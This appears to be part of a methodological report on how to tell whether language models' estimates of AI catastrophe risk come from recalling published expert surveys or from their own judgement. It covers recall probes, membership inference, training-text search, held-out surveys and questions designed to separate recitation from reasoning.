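There is some evidence that models give cautious answers about risk. The discussion in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) links how models describe probability to a known tendency towards cautious, noncommittal language. It suggests that models may be more cautious about medicine and floods than about entertainment, and allows that some of this may be appropriate restraint. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training can make a model appear neutral on party politics while leaving its underlying partisan structure intact. If the same is true of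 AI risk, a model could state 10% when its underlying estimate is quite different.

But alignment training doesn't always reward caution. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also describes evidence that the human preferences used in this training favour confident statements and penalise expressions of doubt, so alignment may not have moved the number towards the middle. Comparing the same model's answers before and after alignment training would help show whether it did.

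Models can also converge on hedged answers when they have no outcome to recall. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The average correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.42 on events from before the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those from after June 2025, with most of the increase among the four Claude models. The paper concludes that the leading models converge on the same hedged predictions for new events. If so, close agreement is weaker evidence of a memorised figure than it seems. The result is flawed, however, because three of the four Claude models had training text from after June 2025, according to the paper's list of cutoffs, and that text may have included some of the supposedly new outcomes.

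### How much copying one answer can hide

Most answers probably have more than one cause, and a simple formula shows how much a mixture can hide. Suppose that a model's answer is a weighted average of one published figure and the model's own judgement:

logit(answer) = w · logit(published) + (1 − w) · logit(own)

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Averaging on this scale keeps every result between 0% and 100%, and it treats a doubling of the odds as the same size of change wherever it happens, so that going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 10% to 18%. The *copying weight*, w, is 0 if the model takes nothing from the published figure and 1 if it simply repeats it. Rearranging the formula gives the judgement behind an answer:

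logit(own) = [logit(answer) − w · logit(published)] / (1 − w)

Suppose a model answers 10%, the published figure is 5% and the copying weight is 0.5. The odds are 1/9 for the answer and 1/19 for the published figure. The model's own estimate and the published figure have equal weight, so the odds for its own estimate are (1/9)² ÷ (1/19) = 19/81, a probability of 19%. The weights below are illustrative.

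| Published figure | Copying weight | Own judgement behind an answer of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 16.2% | 0.5 | 6% |

When a civil servant reads "10%", the model's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe could be 6%, or it could be above 50%. If the published figure is 5%, the implied judgement rises towards 100% as w, the weight on that figure, increases. If the published figure is 16.2%, the survey's mean, the implied judgement falls towards zero. Someone who knows neither the weight nor which figure the model copied can't rule out any judgement.

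Rounding makes this worse, because the formula multiplies any error in the answer's log-odds by 1/(1 − w), which is 5 at a weight of 0.8. If the model rounded to 10% from somewhere between 7.5% and 12.5%, the 69% in the table could be anything from 31% to 89%.

Changing the published figure would help, but asking the same question again doesn't, since all the repeated answers have the same unknown weight. If the survey's median had been 20% instead of 5%, with the arguments unchanged, the three models in the table that drew on the 5% figure would answer 10%, 19% and 28% instead of all answering 10%. This is why experiments that plant a different figure in the prompt or the training text are appealing.

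Even with a good estimate of w, a high weight could come from deliberate deference, like Hinton's, or from mindless repetition. The "own" term is whatever remains after accounting for the published figure. It would include imitation of experts, a habit of rounding and trained caution, so a copying weight of zero wouldn't prove that the model had exercised judgement.

### The same problem in finance

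Economists had this problem when they began testing language models on past events. A model asked to forecast economic growth in 2015 may have read the actual figure. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o's answers for US unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its knowledge cutoff and 0.26 points for later months.

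A researcher wants the forecast that the model would have made if its training had stopped before the event, but sees only the output of a model whose training continued. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of prompts telling the model to use only earlier information can recover that forecast from the output. They argue that each output has two explanations. A correct forecast might come from skill or from memory. A wrong one might be a real forecasting error, or the model might be imitating a forecaster of that period, using what it has read about people's beliefs at the time. Without further assumptions, the forecast the researcher wanted could have been any possible answer, so the observed output carries no information about it.

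The copying-weight formula gives the same result in fewer steps, but the result depends on making no further assumptions. If the civil servant had grounds to believe that the only relevant figure was 5% and that w was at most 0.5, an answer of 10% would narrow the model's own judgement to between 10% and 19%. The proof shows that nothing can be learned from the output alone, so progress has to come from other evidence about what the model stored and how it uses it.

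Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, supply evidence of that kind. They model a forecast as follows:

forecast = true expectation + γ · L · surprise

The true expectation is the best forecast from the information available at the time, and the surprise is the difference between that forecast and the actual outcome. *Memorisation strength*, L, measures how much of this outcome the model has memorised. The *contamination loading*, γ, measures how much memorised outcomes affect the model's forecasts in general. Both run from 0 to 1.

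To measure L, they gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and L is the combined probability it assigned to "up" and "down" as its next word. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared on news of a government loan, the probability of "up" was about 0.9999. For dates after the model's training cutoff, L was practically zero.

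They then gave the model news headlines, had it rate each one as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and regressed the next day's return on the rating, on L, and on the product of the two. If the ratings draw on memory, they should predict returns better where L is high, and the product should have a positive coefficient. The coefficient was positive across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. A one-step better rating went with a 0.14% higher return where L was 0, and a 0.30% higher return where L was 1. A similar test on companies' capital spending gave a weaker result in the same direction.

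In 2024, after the cutoff, the ratings still predicted returns, but the coefficient on the product was no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but it isn't very strong because L hardly varied after the cutoff, which makes its effect hard to estimate. The main result also has a possible innocent explanation. L was highest in years of heavy news coverage, and headlines might predict returns better on heavily covered days. The test is still a real improvement on looking at accuracy alone, although it shows only whether γ is above zero and not how large it is.

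### A question with no known outcome

The finance model is more than loosely similar to the copying weight. Since the surprise is the outcome minus the true expectation, the equation can be rewritten:

forecast = (γ · L) · outcome + (1 − γ · L) · true expectation

This is the same weighted average, but on an ordinary scale instead of log-odds, with the outcome replacing the published figure and γ · L replacing w. The copying weight therefore depends on both how well the model has stored a figure and how much it relies on stored figures when it answers. A model could have memorized the 2023 survey and still have a copying weight near zero, so showing that it can recite the survey doesn't prove that it did so when asked for its own estimate.

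The regression can't be used here because it needs known outcomes. Nobody knows whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so there is no way to measure a forecast's accuracy or check whether memorisation inflated it. The survey median that a model may have memorised is also an opinion, not a fact. Memorising Kodak's share price makes a model's forecast suspiciously good, but a model that repeats the survey median could answer better or worse than it would have by using its own judgement.

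The finance test could be adapted by replacing outcomes with published survey figures. The 2023 survey asked many questions, and some of its results are much better known than others. A tester could measure how well a model recalls each result, then check whether its own answers are closer to those of the surveyed researchers on the questions it recalls best. A positive result would suggest copying, but this test has the same weakness as the finance test. The best-known results probably concern the most discussed questions, and the model has also read the most arguments about those, which could also explain the match. Imitation of experts would be harder to detect because it doesn't depend on recall.

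Comparing models with different training cutoffs is another method that partly applies to AI risk. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to forecast currencies from economic data. GPT-4o's training text extended two years later, but its relative performance was not significantly better in those two years, which Izadyar counts as evidence of reasoning. For AI risk, one could compare answers from models trained before and after a survey came out. The 2023 survey would be a poor choice because its headline median of 5% was the same as in 2022, so an older model could already have stored it. A survey with a surprising result would be a much better test.

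All of these methods need a reliable measure of what a model has stored, and some popular measures are unreliable. *Membership inference* uses a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on seven models with financial prompts. The raw scores seemed to identify very well which models had a given date in their training text, with accuracy as high as 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Most of that accuracy arose because some models score higher than others on any text. Once the team corrected for this, the figure fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. Anyone who applied these scores to AI risk across models as varied as Kauk's could easily mistake a general difference between models for a difference in what they have stored.

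## Checking whether a model has the published figures stored

The simplest way to find out whether a model has stored a survey result is to ask the model for it. Kauk acknowledges that the 2023 survey's question and results may have been in the models' training text, but did not ask any of the 241 models about the survey. An auditor should do this before interpreting any estimate.

The auditor should switch off web access, since a model with a search tool can look up a figure it never stored. The auditor should also ask for the risk estimate in a separate session from the recall questions. A model that has just quoted a median of 5% has that number in its context when it estimates the risk, and one that has just estimated 10% may adjust its account of the survey to match.

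### Five ways to ask

Each prompt below starts a new session.

| Probe | Sample prompt | Hit | Hits expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, what were the median and mean answers to the general extinction question, and how many people answered it? Write 'unknown' for anything you don't remember." | 5%; 16.2%; 1,321 | Perhaps one in five for the median, almost none for the others |
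| Completion | "Fill in the missing numbers: 'Between __% and __% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to…'" | 38 and 51 | Almost none |
| Multiple choice | "Was the mean answer 13.7%, 15.1%, 16.2% or 17.8%?" | 16.2% | One in four |
| Naming the survey | The survey question, word for word, then "Which survey does this come from?" | AI Impacts, or the survey's title | Unknown until tried on other questions |
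| Invented survey | "What was the median answer to the extinction question in the 2023 Tallinn Survey of Machine Learning Authors?" | None: "unknown" is the right reply | Any number is a guess |

Letting a model answer "unknown" discourages it from inventing figures but can also hide figures it has stored. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked three models for the published results of six sets of survey questions, naming the survey each time. The models answered "unknown" in all 180 calls. Doudkin then removed that option and told the models to give their best recollection. Two models complied, and their answers were closer to the published results than when the prompt didn't name the survey. The average error fell from 7.65 to 7.11 percentage points for one and from 8.84 to 7.27 for the other.

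The models may have retained something about results for which they answered "unknown", so an auditor should ask each direct question twice, with and without that option. But the models clearly hadn't retained the published tables. In one survey, 3.9% of people had been victims of a crime, while the models estimated 8.4% without the survey's name and 10.1% with it.

The mean and the sample size are better targets than the median, which a model could easily hit with a round guess.

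Asking a model to complete a passage can recover a number that a direct question doesn't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tried both approaches on 37 models, using Lithuanian versions of workplace questionnaires. They asked for an item by its number, or showed the model one item and asked for the next. An answer counted as recall if it differed from the published wording by no more than 30%, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other. The best model recalled 4.7% of items, and 22 models recalled none. Most GPT-5.4 and Claude models said they didn't know, while several Gemini and open-weight models made up plausible items. This scoring rule suits sentences, but figures have to match exactly because "5%" and "6%" are only one character apart.

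A model that can't produce a figure may still recognise it. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) has models pick the original wording of a test item from slightly altered copies. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DE-COP, a similar test that uses passages from copyrighted works. Models often favour one position in a list, whatever it contains. The quiz therefore first offers only altered copies, to find the positions a model favours, and then puts the original in the other positions.

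For a survey, the false figures should be as precise as the true one and shouldn't be other results from the same survey. For example, the mean for the version of the question with a 100-year limit is 14.4%, so a model that chose 14.4% might have stored the survey and confused two of its results. Testing many figures once each is also better than testing one figure many times, because a model tends to repeat its answer. With 20 figures and four options each, guessing gives five correct answers on average, and ten or more only 1.4% of the time.

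The naming probe matters because Kauk's prompt used the survey's wording without its name, so any recall had to start from the wording. When Doudkin asked models where their estimates came from, they named the right survey in only 30 of 90 replies. In the 45 replies about the Cooperative Election Study, an American academic survey, they never identified it and credited the better-known Pew Research Center 20 times. A model might similarly credit AI Impacts with any question about AI and extinction, so the auditor should also try the probe on questions from other surveys.

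### Scoring the answers

Invented surveys show how readily a model supplies a number for a result it cannot have seen. Suppose a model answers "5%" in 90% of sessions about the real survey and in 60% of sessions about invented ones. If it retrieves the true figure in a share k of the real-survey sessions and guesses in the rest, then

hit rate = k + (1 − k) · guess rate

and k = (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The same formula works for multiple choice, where the guess rate should be about 0.25.

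This correction can be too large, because a model may give the real survey's median when asked about an invented survey. The model is then recalling a stored figure, but the formula counts the answer as a guess. Unusual figures make these cases easy to spot, since a model that gives 16.2% for an invented survey has almost certainly stored the real median.

Wrong answers should be recorded separately from refusals. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four recent models on 1,300 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models had to say whether they recognised the event, name the outcome and list at least two facts that only memory could supply. A correct outcome scored 1 if the supporting facts were sound and 0.5 if they contained clear errors. A wrong outcome scored 0, and the researchers recorded failure to recall separately.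 Under the same rule, a model that gave the survey's median as 5% but wrongly attributed it to 500 professional forecasters would score 0.5.

The team then compared the model's recall with its forecasts. Forecasts were worse when the model had recalled similar past events incorrectly, and this association was about three times as strong as the one between worse forecasts and no recall at all. The team notes that recall and forecasting may both depend on something else, such as how well the training text covered a subject.

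The auditor should also write down any wrong figure a model recalls, not just mark it wrong, because a model can copy only the number it has stored. Grok 4 answered 10% in the Opper poll, which is the same as the incorrect median it recalled for the survey. Compared only with the true median of 5%, its answer would look fairly independent. If many of Kauk's models have stored the same wrong figure, that would explain why they typically answered 10% to a question with a published median of 5%.

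### The exam tests behind these probes

Several of these probes adapt methods for checking whether exam questions appeared in a model's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used three such methods to check six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for prior exposure to MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

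In the masked-option test, the model is given a question with the right answer marked and one wrong option hidden, and has to write the hidden option. The exact wording of a wrong answer is hard to work out, so a close match suggests memory. Across 513 questions, the models reproduced at least half the words of the hidden option 45.8% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time. In a companion test, they correctly supplied a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time. On average, at least one of the two tests flagged 72.5% of questions.

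That last figure probably overstates how much the models had memorised. Reddy and Karmakar put the chance of guessing a missing word at 0.002%, as though models picked words from a dictionary at random, but anyone who understands a sentence can often fill a gap in it. They also had no unseen questions for comparison. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a masked-option test on newly written questions, where models succeeded much less often than on older collections but still sometimes succeeded, perhaps because some lists of options follow a pattern. A similar test in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) couldn't separate contaminated models from clean ones because nearly all the scores were low and close together.

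DeepSeek-R1's results are also odd. It matched at least half the words of 76.6% of the hidden options but never reproduced one exactly, and it never supplied a missing word. Reddy and Karmakar think the model stored the content of the questions without their wording. But it answered only 29% of the original four-option questions correctly, barely better than chance. A scoring program that misread its replies could produce the same pattern.

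For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 questions, one a paraphrase and the other describing the main subjects without naming them. The models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The drop from the originals to the indirect versions was 7.0 points overall, but 19.8 points in both law and ethics. A model that understands the material should do as well on a new version as on the original, provided the new version is no harder and has the same answer. The new versions may not have met that condition, because GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

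Finally, they searched the web for each question and found substantial matching text alongside the correct answer for 13.8% of them. Estimates of contamination for this one exam ranged from 14% to 73%, depending on the method. An auditor who used only one probe, with no controls, could therefore get very different results depending on which probe they chose.

The completion probe is a masked-option test that hides a number. Numbers are better to hide because the surrounding words rarely give them away. The auditor can also reword the prompt, asking about "a large survey of authors at leading AI conferences, run in autumn 2023" without naming it. A model that still gives 16.2% has probably stored the number as a fact about the survey. If it gives the number only when prompted with the paper's exact sentence, it may have stored only a string of words, which seems less likely to affect its answer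 when a civil servant asks for its opinion.

### Token probabilities

Membership inference doesn't rely on the model's willingness to answer. It assumes that a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of text it saw in training. The basic version averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens. A variant called Min-K% Prob, which *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) includes among its contamination tests, uses only the least likely ones:

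score = average of log p(token) over the K% least likely tokens

A high score means the model gave relatively high probabilities to even the hardest words to predict, such as names and figures. Other versions adjust for text that is easy to predict anyway by comparing the result with the text's compressed size or a second model's probabilities.

As Roy and colleagues found with financial prompts, such scores appeared to work across models mostly because the models themselves differed. Tests within a single model were not much more encouraging. Scores from TinyLlama, a small open model, seemed to distinguish text about dates before and after its training cutoff with an accuracy of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But accuracy fell to 0.72 for dates within nine months of the cutoff and 0.38 within three. Memory should also produce a difference close to the cutoff, where the texts are otherwise very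 similar, so the scores evidently reflected gradual changes over time.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger methods can easily beat chance, but they require training several comparison models, which is far too expensive for this purpose. Commercial services also generally withhold the token probabilities that even simple methods need. Recent models have almost certainly seen text about the 2023 survey anyway, and membership inference wouldn't show whether they can retrieve its results.

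Token probabilities have a more promising use with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The auditor can enter a sentence about the survey, stop just before the number, and compare the probability of "16.2" with those of "15.1" and "17.8". The sentence and the model stay the same, so neither can explain a difference in probability. Gao and colleagues used much the same method when they compared the probabilities of "up", "down" and "unknown" for share prices.

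### Searching the training text

For a few models, the auditor can search the training text. The developers of OLMo, a family of fully open models, have released its training text, and *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches it within seconds for exact matches to a model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool looks for the longest matching runs of words and ignores shorter matches inside them. It uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the index, so the tool can find them without reading the whole collection.

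A search for "5%" alone would return many pages about inflation and interest rates, so the auditor has to include nearby words such as "median" and "human extinction". Counting the matches for each figure in that context would show whether 5%, 10% or 16.2% appears most often in the training data, and so which number a blend of those sources would probably be closest to. The tool finds only exact matches, so the auditor would need separate searches for "five percent" and "one in twenty".

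Finding a figure in a model's training text doesn't prove that the model retained it. The larger problem is that the companies behind the most widely used models keep their training text private, so a count of how often a figure appears in OLMo's training text is at best a rough guide to what ChatGPT or Claude learned from.

### Famous and obscure surveys

A model should remember a result better if its training text repeated it often. GPT-4o's near-perfect recall of US unemployment rates and the 37 models' poor recall of Lithuanian questionnaires fit that pattern. Among surveys about AI, the 2023 survey received wide press coverage, but few texts are likely to have repeated the results from the Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before that event was in the 40–60% band.

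The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel is probably somewhere in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of its experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. An auditor could ask a model about all three surveys. If it gives 5% as the Harvard audience's median, it is probably attaching the famous result to a similar question.

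The raw answers to the 2023 survey are public, so the auditor could also calculate unpublished results, such as the mean for a small subgroup. Doudkin tried this with the Cooperative Election Study. The models' estimates were off by 2 to 5 points on average for the national percentages, but by about 7.5 for three unpublished subgroups. Repeating the national figures for those subgroups would have given an error of 7.0 points. Subgroups are harder to estimate anyway, but the result is what one would expect from models that know the national figures and little else.

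*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports the fullest test on obscure surveys. Seven models answered a security training institute's annual surveys of people who monitor organisations' computer networks for attacks, from 2017 to 2025 except for 2020. For each survey, the researchers told each model to imagine that it was that year's group of respondents and to give a percentage for every option, and they repeated this ten times. The models matched the published percentages poorly and failed to track how the practitioners' answers changed from year to year.

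The models don't seem to have been reciting the published reports, but they may have stored percentages that they never used, because the prompt asked for role-play instead of recall. Most of the models were also old or small by 2026 standards. For both reasons, the study is weak evidence about what a current model would do with a survey that newspapers have covered for years.

Kauk's models gave similar estimates of AI risk whatever their release date. This could be a sign of recitation, but it may have other causes, because the security models' answers also did not follow events, apparently without any recitation.

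### Storing a figure and using it

A model that passes every probe may still have a copying weight near zero. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models that recalled more of the questionnaires were no better at imitating the people who filled them in (correlation −0.04), although recall was so rare that a real link would have been hard to detect.

A model's failure to quote a figure also doesn't show that the figure had no influence. Doudkin's models declined 180 times and then did slightly better when pressed. A model might also have learned from thousands of articles that researchers put the risk at "5 or 10 percent" without storing which survey reported it, and no question about a named survey would reveal that.

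Comparing models would be more informative. An auditor could ask all 241 of Kauk's models for the survey's median in fresh sessions and compare the answers with the models' own risk estimates. If the estimates come from memory, models that give the median as 5% should estimate a lower risk than models that give it as 10%, at least among models of similar price and age. Even a clear pattern could be misleading, because a model that doesn't have the median stored might base its answer on its own risk estimate.

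## Changing the question so that recall and judgement come apart

Even a complete list of what a model has stored wouldn't show whether a stored figure shaped its answer. To test that, an auditor needs questions that a model repeating published figures would answer differently from a model weighing the considerations. Kauk's question doesn't provide this test, because both models could give the same answer.

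The table lists four ways to change the question. Researchers have tried most of them on other subjects, but hardly at all on AI risk.

| Design | A reciting model | A coherent judge | Tried on AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which researchers' answers conflict | Reproduces the conflict | Gives answers that fit together | Apparently not |
| Held-out survey | Repeats an older figure | May or may not match the experts | Only for AI-assisted cyberattacks |
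| Fabricated twin | Answers differently for AI and for an invented technology with the same properties | Gives both about the same risk | No, only for products and organisations |
| One stated fact changed | Gives the same number | Moves in the direction the fact implies | Partly, for the pace of AI progress |

### Questions on which researchers' answers conflict

The 2023 survey's medians were 10% for extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI, but 5% for the same outcomes from AI in general. A model that reproduces this contradiction is probably not working from a single coherent view of the risk.

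To run the test, an auditor would ask a model the general question in one set of new sessions and the control question in another, using the survey's wording and leaving out Kauk's list of possible causes. The sessions are separate because a model given both questions together can use the relation between them to adjust its answers. A model that recites the survey's medians should answer 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question, and one that recites the means should answer 16.2% and 19.4%. A model that judges the risk coherently should give the control question the same probability or a lower one.

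Going by Kauk's data, one model's answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. With five sessions per question, as in Kauk's study, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using 20 sessions per question would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points.

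We would learn little from equal answers to the two questions. Kauk's models named loss of control as the most likely cause of catastrophe in 88% of their answers. A model that puts the total risk at 10% and attributes four-fifths of it to loss of control should answer 8% to the control question, but it would answer 10% if it tends to round. A model that had blended many published figures into 10% might also answer 10% to both questions. Only a clearly higher answer to the control question than to the total-risk question would be informative.

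Even that wouldn't prove recall. People often judge an event more likely once somebody has described how it could happen, and a model may have picked up the same habit from human writing without storing any survey result. The auditor can check for this with new pairs of questions that have the same logical form. For example, the auditor could ask in one session about the chance that AI contributes to a pandemic that kills a million people, and in another about the chance that a pathogen designed with AI's help escapes from a laboratory and causes such a pandemic. If the model makes the mistake as often on new pairs as on the survey's pair, it is either judging carelessly or imitating people who do. If it makes the mistake only on the survey's pair, recall is the better explanation.

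The survey's other conflict is the 69-year gap between the dates it gives for a 50% chance of automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116). The gap isn't peculiar to one year's sample, since the dates Grace and colleagues give for earlier rounds are 75 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022. A model that recites the survey should put the two milestones decades apart, while one that judges coherently should put them close together. The auditor should score the gap and ignore the dates, because a current model may have moved both dates earlier to reflect recent progress but kept the old gap.

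Some of the 69-year gap may come from differences in wording. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and think of an occupation likely to be among the last. This may well have drawn their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. The auditor should therefore ask the model for both dates in two ways, once as the survey did and once with the same assumption in both questions and no preliminary questions about jobs. If the model's gap shrinks to a few years in the matched version, the model was responding to the wording, but if the gap stays near 70 years, the model seems to have copied it from the survey.

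A lesser-known conflict in the same survey could help to separate recall from expert imitation. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they had to name a year and 34 years away when they had to name a probability. Both groups had the same definition, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. The headline forecast combines the two groups, and far fewer texts are likely to have repeated the separate figures than the dates 2047 and 2116. A coherent judge should show neither the 17-year gap nor the 69-year gap between those dates. A model that shows only the 69-year gap is probably recalling famous dates, while one that shows both may be imitating the way people answer such questions.

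These conflicts are public, which weakens the test. In a comment on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page where people bet play money on the next survey's result, one trader warned that two of the survey's wordings "give very different answers". A model that had read enough remarks like this could make its own answers consistent and pass the test from memory, so failing is stronger evidence of recall than passing is of judgement. The test would need only 20 sessions per question, and Kauk's 241 models would be an obvious place to start.

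### Held-out surveys

A model without web access cannot recall the results of a *held-out survey*, one whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

For AI risk, the best current candidate is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collected forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

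The panel also answered without being given a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's median answers alongside forecasts that four leading language models produced for a similar question on 10 September 2026.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
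| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the median for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

This spread makes the wave a good test. A model that repeated 5% or 10% from the 2023 survey would be far too high for every 2030 forecast, and would match the experts only under the rapid scenario after 2030 and on the 2100 forecast without a scenario. The slow-progress figure of 0.08% is the most useful, because a model wouldn't arrive at it by favouring round numbers or repeating a well-known estimate.

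A model trained before the results came out could still get close to them, so the auditor should compare models with cutoffs before and after publication. Both groups answer the panel's questions in the panel's wording, with web access off. If the newer models come closer to the experts, they may have stored the results, but they may also just be better forecasters. A second survey that came out too late for either group can show how much of the improvement is general:

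effect of publication = (old error − new error on LEAP) − (old error − new error on the later survey)

Here "error" means the average distance, in log-odds, between a group's answers and the experts' medians. Suppose the older models have an error of 1.2 on LEAP and the newer ones 0.4, while on the later survey the errors are 1.1 and 0.9. The newer models' error is then lower by 0.8 on LEAP but by only 0.2 on the later survey, and having read the LEAP results plausibly explains the 0.6 difference.

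A newer model may also have information that the experts lacked. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel had just given a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models, but a model with information about it has good reason to give a higher probability than the panel did. The comparison therefore works best on questions least affected by recent news.

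Nobody seems to have run this comparison. The institute collected the four models' forecasts in the table after the panel's results were out, and designed the exercise to use the latest information, so the forecasts are not a held-out test. They still provide some evidence about recitation. The models' median rose 26-fold between the 2030 and 2100 deadlines, whereas a model with one stock answer for AI risk would give about the same figure for both. The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were also two to three times as high as the panel's, so they were not simply repeating its figures. The models disagreed with each other more than Kauk's results might suggest. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

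The models may have given higher numbers because they expected fast progress. Their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are close to the experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario. If so, the numbers reflect a judgement about the pace of AI as much as about its dangers. An auditor could test this explanation by giving the models the panel's two scenarios.

We can use other questions from the same wave to vary the severity of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but only a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, uses a threshold in between, of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at more than 10% under business as usual. A model that answers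 about 10% at every level of severity is responding to the general topic of AI risk rather than to the event described.

The most natural held-out survey would be AI Impacts' 2024 round, the successor to the survey that models are suspected of reciting. AI Impacts still doesn't seem to have published it, and in March 2026 the creator of the Manifold market on the survey extended the market's deadline to wait for the results. Traders put a 69% chance on the median for an "extremely bad" outcome rising above 5%. A rise would make the survey much more useful for this purpose, because if the median stayed at 5%, a model could match the new result by recalling the old one. Until the results appear, anyone can record and publish current models' answers, which would avoid later arguments about whether those models had already read the results.

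A survey with a surprising result may already exist. In 2023, 35% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed said that somewhat or much slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the two results don't measure a change of opinion exactly. But a model that relied only on the 2023 figure would probably guess too low for the new survey, while one that could work out how a year of rapid progress had affected researchers might not.

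Such a success would rule out recall of the new survey but not imitation of experts. Models can predict people's answers to questions whose results they haven't seen, though so far not very well. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections, then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model was exactly right 52.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, and the prompts included how the whole population had answered. A conventional statistical model trained on about 960 of the respondents reached 58.3%. The language models did best on the question of which party was most competent (67%) and worst on Taiwan's independence (23%), on which the statistical model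 was right 56% of the time.

An auditor could apply the same method to AI risk, because the individual answers to the 2023 survey are public. The auditor would give a model a researcher's views on timelines and safety research, then test how well it predicts that researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction. A model that does this well could match the results of a new survey through imitation alone.

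A more direct check is to ask a model, in separate sessions, for its own estimate and for its prediction of the LEAP experts' median. If the two numbers match on many questions, the model's "own" estimate is probably a prediction of what experts would say. If they differ, the model is at least treating the two requests differently, and eventual outcomes can sometimes show which number was more accurate. For example, the panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026, with medians of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. If a model's own estimates differed from its predictions of the experts' medians and proved more accurate over many such questions, neither recall nor imitation would explain the improvement. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so success on questions like cybercrime losses would be only indirect evidence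 about a model's extinction estimate.

### Fabricated twins

Another way to prevent recall is to ask about something that doesn't exist. A *fabricated twin* has the same form as a real item but is invented, so the model can't have stored anything about it. If a model is given the same information about both but treats them differently, a likely cause is something it stored about the real item.

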